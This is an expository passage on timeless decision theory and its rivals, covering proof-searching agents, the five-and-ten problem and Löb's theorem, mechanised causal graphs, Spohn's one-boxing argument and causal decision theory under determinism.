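If the environment is a program, an agent can try to prove what each act would lead to, without drawing a graph. Let *A* be the act that the agent's program returns and *U* the payoff that the environment's program returns. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u". It can use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to state and prove facts about programs.

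In Andy's game, the environment's program includes the predictor's simulation of him. There is a short proof that if Andy's program returns "opaque box alone", the simulation does too, so the payoff is $1,000,000. This proof connects the simulation to Andy's program, so nobody has to mark the simulation as an instance of his computation.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even when there is no predictor. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it will get whatever it takes. Suppose it follows a rule that looks reasonable: take the $5 if there is a proof of what each bill would pay on which the $5 pays more, and otherwise take the $10. Let *S* now be the statement

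"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

The agent's own rule makes *S* provable, in the following steps.

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *S*. By its rule, the agent takes the $5, and so it gets $5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. This reasoning uses only the agent's program and the rules of the game, so one can carry it out in Peano Arithmetic.
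4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if Peano Arithmetic proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*.
5. There is therefore a proof of *S*, and the agent takes the $5.

Step 4 is surprising because one would expect "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" to hold for any statement and to be no reason to believe *S*. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general. To see why proving it for a particular *S* is enough to prove *S*, let *L* be a sentence equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true". Suppose *L* is provable. Then it is also provable that *L* is provable, and combining this with *L* gives a proof of *S*. We have assumed that if *S* is provable, it is true, so *S* is true. This argument proves "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true", which is equivalent to *L*. So *L* is provable, and *S* follows.

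The statement the agent proved, "if I take the $10, I get nothing", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10" directly from the rules. Both statements are true for the same agent, so it can't use this kind of "if" to work out which bill is better.

### Making the proofs trustworthy

One remedy is for the agent to first look for a proof that it won't take one of the bills, and to take that bill if it finds one. Taking the $10 pays $10, so *S* can be true only if the agent doesn't take it, and any proof of *S* would therefore give the agent a proof that it won't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, which would make *S* false. So there is no proof of *S*, as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths.

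This also gives the argument from visible inconsistency some of the protection it needed. An agent that follows the remedy can never prove in Peano Arithmetic which act it will reject, so it cannot rule out any of its options by such a proof. But anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic can reason as in the last paragraph and conclude that the agent will take the $10. If the agent trusts Peano Arithmetic too, it can predict its own choice in the same way, even though it cannot prove in Peano Arithmetic which act it will reject.

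Soares and Fallenstein describe a different algorithm, which starts with the best possible outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If it finds one, it returns that policy. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a way to get $10, and it can prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. It can't prove that taking the $5 leads to $10. If it could, it might take the $5 and get only $5, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So it takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014) with the general result that an agent choosing for itself in this way picks the best policy for which an outcome is provable.

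Their own example is a blackmail case like the one used for FDT, except that the blackmailer makes her forecast by studying a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing, and it refuses to pay because it can prove that refusing leads to this outcome. The proof works because the copy would refuse as well, and the agent can find it without being told that the code she studies is a copy of its own. It can't prove the same about paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed.

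### What each approach still lacks

Soares and Fallenstein compare this algorithm with a version of UDT that intervenes on a graph much as TDT does. Neither satisfies them.

| | Intervening on a graph | Searching for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to supply | A graph of physical and logical connections | Programs for the agent and its environment |
| A copy in another programming language | The modeller has to recognise it | A proof can establish the connection |
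| An opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time | Easy to draw, but no general rule produces the graph | No proof of any single outcome |
| An act that the agent provably won't take | The result depends on the arrows | The act can provably lead to anything |
| Computing power | Depends on the graph | An ability to settle whether a proof exists, which no computer has |

They excuse the last requirement because they want to define the best policy and don't expect anyone to run it. They take the other problems more seriously.

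The algorithm can fail when it judges a program other than the one that is choosing. Suppose a program always returns "low", and "high", "medium" and "low" would pay 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that the program never returns "medium", which makes the statement "if it returns 'medium', it gets 3" provable too. The algorithm may therefore recommend "medium" if it considers that option before "high". Benson-Tilsen's result doesn't help, because the program ignores the recommendation and the false condition stays false. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. But people often ask what someone should have done when they already know what that person did, so the first question can't be dismissed entirely.

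More computing power can also leave an agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that can simulate her completely. She reasons that the agent will predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. In its proofs, the agent treats her 9 as fixed, although she chose it only because she had reasoned about how the agent would respond.

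Drescher distilled a similar problem, called "agent simulates predictor", from examples by Dai and others in 2010. One defence of UDT is that an agent can treat a predictor it can simulate like a rock, because nothing the agent does affects the predictor's forecast. Drescher replied that this is true in UDT's sense of "affects", but that UDT can't be used to show that its own sense is the right one for making decisions.

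To handle chance, the agent could replace proofs with probabilities and estimate the expected payoff conditional on its program returning each act. But if it is certain that it won't take an act, that act has probability zero and the conditional expectation is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this brings back one of EDT's difficulties. Making the agent slightly unpredictable gives every act a positive probability, but the agent may still misjudge what the acts are worth. In their example, an agent almost always takes a worse act and takes the best one only if cosmic rays damage it. When it considers the best act, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay to be reset, so it undervalues that act.

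The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Andy intends to take both boxes, but in 1% of games a random device that the predictor can't foresee makes him take only the opaque box. The predictor expects him to take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Andy gets nothing whenever the device intervenes, and he concludes that taking one box is worthless. But he has only learned what happens when something overrides his decision, whereas TDT evaluates a choice by considering what would happen if his computation had returned a different decision.

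An agent's beliefs can also keep it making a bad choice. In Drescher's probabilistic version of the five-and-ten problem, act B pays $5, while act A pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true, in which case it pays nothing. The agent thinks the sentence is 10% likely to be true, so A ought to be worth $9. But it also believes that the sentence would be more than 50% likely to be true if it chose A, which makes A worth less than $5. It therefore chooses B and never finds out that it was wrong about A. Drescher used this example to object to a proposed test for whether an agent's probabilities about logical sentences are coherent, because the agent's beliefs appeared to pass the test. Logical induction doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a bet about what follows from an act is cancelled whenever the agent does something else.

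### What a satisfactory account would deliver

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) did not solve the problem for FDT. Their formula takes the graph as an input, and they acknowledge that they have no general account of what would follow if a function had a different output. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) avoids the question by having the agent look for processes that match its own way of deciding. Such an agent would presumably treat the digit of π as fixed, since the digit doesn't resemble a decision. This method is enough for copies and many predictors, but it finds only some of the arrows and doesn't explain what makes an arrow correct.

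A satisfactory account would start from a description of the world and the agent's program and determine which facts change when the agent supposes a different output. In Drescher's problem, the simulation should change and the digit of π should stay the same, whether the player saw the million or deduced that it was there. The account would also have to explain why Dai's program describes the problem correctly and Drescher's alternative doesn't. If a person has to choose between the two descriptions, the account has assumed what it was meant to derive.

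The account would also have to work for options that the agent knows it will reject. Taking the $10 should be worth $10 even to an agent that is certain to take the $5, and returning "high" should be worth 3 even to a program that always returns "low". The account would need to give probabilities as well as proofs, so that an agent could use it against an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time or a predictor that reasons about the agent only roughly.

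Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that such an account exists, or even that it is meaningful to ask what would follow from a logical impossibility. The examples give some reason for hope, because people who understand Drescher's problem mostly agree that the digit should stay fixed, and nobody is tempted to leave the $10 on the table. But people may be judging these cases by thinking about physical causes or long runs of players, which would explain their agreement without giving TDT a rule for intervening on mathematical facts.

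## Whether the theory is still a causal decision theory

TDT takes its method from causal decision theory, but its agent intervenes on the output of a computation rather than on a physical act. Whether it is still a causal theory depends on whether "causal" refers to the method or to the kind of influence that the arrows in its graph represent.

### What TDT keeps and what it gives up

Yudkowsky notes that some people define a causal decision theory as one that uses inherently causal language, and that TDT is causal by this definition. Statisticians long distrusted such language and preferred counterfactual probabilities, which give the chance of one event if another were to happen but don't record which event depends on which. Yudkowsky says TDT could be restated in those terms too. He keeps the causal arrows because they show how the agent arrives at its counterfactual probabilities, and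 TDT and CDT differ in this step.

The two theories also agree in most ordinary decisions. Suppose that nobody forecasts the agent's choice and no other process carries out its computation. The only arrow out of *C*, the node for the computation's output, then leads to the agent's own act, so

p(o | do(C = a), k) = p(o | do(a), k)

for every outcome, and the advice is the same. Yudkowsky wanted a theory with this property, so that CDT would turn out to be a special case of something more general.

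Under TDT, the agent counts benefits that its act does not cause. In Andy's game, the arrow from *C* to the simulation means only that the simulation would have chosen differently if the computation had returned something else. It does not represent a physical influence. TDT is therefore not a causal theory by the standard that leads causal theorists to take both boxes.

TDT fits better with counterfactual decision theories than with causal ones, and a name that reflects this may be better, although its agent supposes a different output instead of a different act. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* defends the view that an agent should judge an act by what would probably happen if it performed the act. Philosophers have usually treated this view as one formulation of CDT. The paper calls that a mistake, because causation can occur without counterfactual dependence, and vice versa. If two people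 each throw a rope to a drowning swimmer and either rope would have been enough, one of them may cause the rescue although it would have happened anyway. An act can also constitute a good outcome instead of causing it.

One-boxers can use counterfactuals without believing in backward causation. According to *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, a one-boxer who says that the box would have been empty if she had taken both is describing the closest world in which she takes both. If the predictor is right in every possible world, it foresaw her choice in that world too. The paper calls this contingent free choice. Under independent free choice, the past is the same in all the worlds she considers, so the contents of the box are too. A common cause can also make one event depend counterfactually on another that doesn't cause it.

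### Mechanised causal graphs

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli describe FDT as CDT with two changes. Their graphs pair each ordinary variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. In the sidewalk example, the sprinkler's mechanism could be the settings on a timer, which determine how likely the sprinkler is to run in each season. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to everything the agent might observe.

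In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the player's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor responds to the kind of player it has studied. Write *D* for the act, *R* for the decision rule, *x* for what the agent has observed and *U* for utility. The three theories then maximise different quantities:

EDT: E(U | D = d, x)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), x)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r)).

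One of the two changes is in the formulas. An FDT agent intervenes on its rule instead of its act and doesn't condition on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updatelessness. The other change is in the graph, where the arrows can stand for logical dependence as well as physical influence.

The Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs with identical source code shows the difference between becoming updateless and replacing physical causation with logical causation. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code on one machine only, while a logical intervention supposes that the code compiles differently everywhere. An updateless agent that keeps physical causation therefore defects, since its rule has no influence on the other program's rule, but an updateless agent that uses logical causation cooperates.

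TDT adopts logical causation in full but only part of updatelessness, since its agent still holds fixed any observation that doesn't depend on its output. An "updateful" agent conditions on everything it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues give the answers of six theories to the first three problems in the table, and their formulas also determine those theories' answers to counterfactual mugging. TDT's answers follow from its rule for known facts.

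| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defects | refuses |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperates | refuses |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperates | refuses |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defects | pays |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperates | pays |
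| FDT | one box | one box | cooperates | pays |
| TDT | one box | one box | cooperates | refuses |

No other row matches TDT's. Updateful FDT comes closest, but an updateful FDT agent conditions on the million it can see, whereas a TDT agent recalculates whether the million would be there.

Logical causation also makes it harder to find out what the graph should contain. One could estimate the probabilities CDT requires by assigning randomly chosen acts to agents facing the same problem, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, one could assign decision rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn the probabilities FDT requires, and TDT shares this problem.

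### Dai's evidential version

When Wei Dai and Yudkowsky first compared their theories, Dai said that Yudkowsky seemed to have specified a "causal" timeless theory and that his own could be called "evidential". To evaluate a strategy, Dai's agent provisionally assumes, as an axiom, that its algorithm is equivalent to that strategy. It then revises its logical probabilities and calculates the expected utility. This seemed simpler to Dai, and he asked what the causal version added.

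Yudkowsky answered that the graph screens off causes and shows the direction of dependence. In one of Drescher's examples, an agent that crosses a street only when the road is clear could assume that it crosses and infer that the road must be clear. It would then step into traffic because it had reasoned from effect to cause. Deleting the arrows into *C* blocks that inference, but an agent that treats its choice as an axiom needs another way to block it.

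Yudkowsky also suspected that the contrast might disappear in a theory that never updates. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only observed frequencies and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers regard as badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The two theories agree on the termite letter, because an updateless evidential agent compares the average losses of people who would pay and people who would refuse, and so refuses. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended his own theory to be evidential, but because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, they prefer to class it with the theories that use logical causation.

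### Determining an outcome without changing it

Yudkowsky thinks CDT's appeal rests largely on a confusion about change. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem from Gardner's 1974 column, in which the second box is also transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large whole number. The player gets $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but she cannot test it. The predictor chose a prime only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime.

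Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change a decision either, since a fixed computation has one output. Something changes when it has different values at different times, as when an egg is whole at seven and broken at eight. Tomorrow's events will happen in only one way, so nobody changes them in this sense. When people say they have changed the future, they have changed what they predict. Yudkowsky would therefore drop the word "change" and say that a choice *determines* an outcome, even if the choice is itself determined.

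He contrasts this with a world in which choices would be useless. An alien author writes a novel and has living people act it out, with hidden machinery to correct them whenever they depart from the plot. If a character refuses to start a war, the machinery changes his mind or finds someone else to start it. In a deterministic world without such machinery, the outcome is just as fixed, but people's choices help determine it.

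This refutes the argument that the player should take both boxes because their contents can no longer change. It doesn't refute the dominance argument, which requires only that the choice have no causal influence on the contents. A causal decision theorist can adopt Yudkowsky's vocabulary and say that the player's act determines whether she gets the extra $1,000 but not whether she gets the million.

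TDT also needs a more careful account of Gardner's case than the word "determine" provides. Suppose the slip shows a prime number, *N*. The player shouldn't conclude that *N* would have been composite if she had taken both boxes, any more than she should think her choice affects a digit of π. In TDT's graph, an arrow runs from her computation to the forecast, and another from the forecast to the number the predictor wrote. If her computation had returned "both boxes", the slip would have shown a different number, and *N* would still have been prime. She therefore recalculates which number is on the slip, as the hitchhiker recalculates whether the driver offers a ride.

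An evidential agent makes the same choice for a different reason. Given that the slip shows *N*, she treats taking one box as evidence that *N* is prime. A causal agent holds fixed both what the slip shows and whether *N* is prime, so she takes both boxes.

### Trying the other option

Yudkowsky has three arguments for TDT's way of supposing a different choice, besides the argument that a TDT agent avoids worlds it can already see are inconsistent. One relies on the experiment of trying the other option once out of curiosity. Causal theorists would instead have an unforeseen outside force push the agent into the other option. To compare the two tests, suppose the predictor is perfect and a player reliably takes one box, so the box is full.

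| How she comes to take both boxes | What she gets | TDT's value for both boxes | CDT's value, if she expects a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides to, and the predictor foresees it | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An unforeseen outside force presses the button | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each theory passes only its own test. But a TDT agent can predict the second result by setting the act in her graph and leaving *C* alone, and a causal agent can predict the first by treating her decision as evidence. The experiments therefore don't show which number an agent should use when choosing.

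Yudkowsky concedes that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable, because they disagree about the results of decisions that nobody made. He still counts it in TDT's favour that its agent doesn't have to change its predictions before an experiment. But the player in the ordinary game isn't motivated by curiosity, so this experiment, like one that persuades players to switch, tests a different computation.

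Yudkowsky also argues that a TDT agent describes herself with the same graph she would use for anyone else in her position, whereas his causal agent Bob predicts other players with one graph and evaluates his own options with another. Yudkowsky's broader reason for wanting a single graph is that agents are physical parts of the world, which he illustrates with the example of someone dropping an anvil on their own head. He therefore prefers a representation that draws no special boundary around the person deciding.

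TDT doesn't remove that boundary entirely. Yudkowsky observes that a causal graph of the whole universe, including everyone who might experiment on it, would leave nobody outside to intervene. But a TDT agent still intervenes on *C* when it evaluates its own options, by deleting any arrows into that node. It would leave those arrows in place to predict somebody else. An agent that wanted no such exception would do better with EDT, which cuts no arrows. The argument favours TDT over CDT only because TDT's cut leaves the agent connected to its copies and to anyone who forecasts its choice.

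Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that TDT agents end up richer. Lewis's reply to this kind of argument is that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Yudkowsky also uses the money more modestly, recommending that we find an agent that systematically gets rich and then ask whether its reasoning is coherent and appealing in its own right. Used this way, the money is a reason to examine TDT, but the theory still has to be defended on other grounds.

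### One box by ordinary causation

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues for taking one box in Newcomb's problem using only ordinary causal arrows. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it self-pitying to explain one-boxers' greater riches by saying that the problem rewards irrationality: "This must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality."

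He starts with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would cause a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, it seems she can't intend to.

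Spohn's solution puts the decision in the graph as a variable separate from the act. The decision is a state of mind, a set of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If the person makes a firm decision to drink before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking at noon. She should compare the possible decisions by their effects and decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

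Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells, whose tickle defence led to taking both boxes, supposed that some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the player's decision, but Spohn supposes that the decision causes the prediction. He compares this to a perverse version of the smoking case, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A causal theorist should then want people not to have the desire, and a rational person wouldn't smoke.

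The player in Newcomb's problem seems to decide after the predictor has left, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. He answers that she may have been committed to one box all along without having thought about it, and only discovers this when she deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa. Spohn admits that this answer may be the weak part of his account.

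Spohn's graph looks much like TDT's, with one variable that has arrows to both the forecast and the act. His variable is a physical state that exists before the forecast, but TDT's is a logical node with no position in time, so a TDT agent doesn't need to have been committed in advance.

Spohn's method and TDT also differ about copies. If someone makes a firm decision and is then copied, the decision physically causes what both copies do, so Spohn's method can recommend cooperation. Suppose instead that two laboratories independently write the same program. Neither program's state causes the other's, and no earlier commitment causes both. On a purely physical graph the programs should defect, while TDT has them cooperate. Updateless CDT has the same limit as Spohn's method. The player's physical decision rule existed when the predictor studied it, so it can affect whether the box is filled,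 but it can't influence a separately built copy.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, is closer to TDT. It adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal graph and also concludes that the player should take one box. If such additions are acceptable, a theorist can defend one-boxing without assuming that the player decided before the prediction.

The argument that Andy may be the simulation also supports one-boxing by ordinary causation, but it needs assumptions that TDT doesn't. The predictor has to make its forecast by creating someone who could be Andy, so the argument doesn't apply to a predictor that takes shortcuts or judges him after a conversation. The simulation must also care about more than money in its own pocket, or it would have no reason to fill a box for somebody else. The argument also fails if the predictor convinces the simulated Andy that he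 is the original. A causal agent who believes this takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the real Andy gets $1,000. A TDT agent who is told the same thing still takes one box.

In Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem (2001), which Yudkowsky describes, a causal agent's choice depends on whether he can still influence what is in the box. The predictor fills the box before the choice in about half of all games and after it in the rest. A second predictor, who has never been wrong, says that either the player will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or the player will take one box and the first predictor has already acted.

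If the causal agent expects to take both boxes, he should think that his choice will affect the contents, which favours taking one box. If he expects to take one, he should think that the contents are already fixed, which favours taking both. Let *s* be his probability that the first predictor moves second. Taking one box is better by 999,000*s* − 1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000,000*s* − 1,000 dollars, so he prefers one box when *s* is above 0.1% and both when it is below. A TDT agent avoids this problem because the contents match its output whether the predictor moves first or second, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

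### When the past and the laws fix the choice

Causal theorists have a related difficulty with determinism, even when nobody predicts the agent. *Decision-making under determinism* illustrates it with someone choosing whether to raise or lower her arm. She has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so it seems she should hold both fixed when comparing her options. But if the world is deterministic, the past and the laws together leave her only one option.

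According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), most philosophers follow Lewis and imagine a "small miracle" that breaks the laws of nature to bring about the different act while the background conditions stay the same. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps the laws and supposes that earlier conditions were different. A TDT agent keeps both the laws and the starting state, and supposes that its computation produced a different output. It therefore considers a mathematical impossibility rather than a broken law.

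*Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) argues that CDT leaves an act's expected utility undefined whenever the agent thinks its choice might be predetermined. If a state of the world rules out an act, combining the two is inconsistent, so the agent can't assign the combination a sensible utility. Yet the reasoning that supports taking both boxes gives the combination a probability above zero, so the expected utility calculation has to include it.

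The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned the difficulty into an argument about a bet, which Sandgren and Williamson try to answer on behalf of causal theorists in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). Let *P* be the claim that the universe was once in a certain state and obeys certain laws. The agent must take one of two bets on *P*, and she knows that she will take Bet B if *P* is true and Bet A if it is false.

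| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $10 | wins $1 |
| Bet B | wins $2 | loses $10 |

A causal agent takes Bet A, because her choice has no influence on *P* and Bet A pays more whether or not *P* is true. But she can't win the $10, because if *P* is true she takes Bet B. Anyone who takes Bet A gets $1, and anyone who takes Bet B gets $2.

Some causal theorists deny that an agent faces a real decision if she frames her situation so that each state of the world entails an act. James Joyce says that such an agent is only working out what she will do. Sandgren and Williamson object that people can sensibly give advice in such cases. Suppose one state guarantees that a person takes a bet and loses $100, another guarantees that she takes it and wins $200, and a third guarantees that she declines and gets $100. Someone nearly certain of the first state should decline, and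 someone nearly certain of the second should accept.

In their own theory, Selective CDT, the agent first removes every combination of act and state that she knows would break the laws. For each act, she then conditions her probabilities on the states that remain, and chooses the act with the highest causal expected utility. Only the $1 outcome remains for Bet A and only the $2 outcome for Bet B, so she takes Bet B. In Newcomb's problem, a mistaken forecast would not break the laws, so she removes nothing and takes both boxes.

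Ahmed holds that a causal theory must give weight to what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a theory is causal if it uses causal reasoning to calculate expected utility, and that other reasoning may decide which outcomes enter the calculation. A defender of TDT could make a similar claim, since a TDT agent also calculates with interventions on a graph. But Sandgren and Williamson only exclude outcomes from the calculation, whereas TDT also credits the agent with outcomes that its act doesn't physically influence.

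Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Selective CDT always recommends taking both boxes, as its inventors hoped it would. It might recommend taking only one in Andy's game. Suppose Andy is certain that the simulation is exact and that the laws rule out any hardware fault. Then taking both boxes when the opaque one is full would break the laws, and so would taking one box when it is empty. Once he removes those outcomes, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, as under TDT.

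If the hardware has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, no outcome is certain to break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure an agent must be that an outcome breaks the laws before removing it. If certainty is necessary, Andy goes back to taking both boxes. If 99% confidence is enough, he takes one box, but a slight change in his confidence around 99% can reverse his choice. TDT's values barely change in either case, because the link between his output and the simulation weakens only in proportion to the chance of a fault.

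Other replies attribute the problem to the theory of counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, observe that standard CDT recommends betting against Newtonian physics however confident one is that it is true. They trace this to the usual account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been broken if someone had acted differently. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces the counterexamples to the standard view that a different choice would require either broken laws or a different distant past. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes that an agent hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts.

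Adam Elga has argued that no way of supposing an act can give causal theorists both the right answer to a bet on the laws of nature and a recommendation to take two boxes when the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend on the same laws. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that laws can serve as predictors, and that an agent's beliefs about what depends on her acts may change with her decision. She denies that a causal agent must evaluate both problems using the same kind of supposition and the same starting probabilities.

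TDT doesn't give a clear answer to Ahmed's bet either. If the agent reads *P* as a claim about how particles were once arranged, *P* is upstream of her starting state, like the gene in the gum case. Intervening on *C* doesn't change *P*, so she takes Bet A and gets $1. If she reads *P* as a claim about what the past would lead to, then working out whether *P* is true includes working out the result of her own computation, so *C* has an arrow to *P*. Setting *C* to "Bet B" makes *P* true and pays $2, while setting it to "Bet A" makes *P* false and pays $1, so she takes Bet B. She would need a general account of logical dependence to choose between these graphs, and TDT still lacks one.
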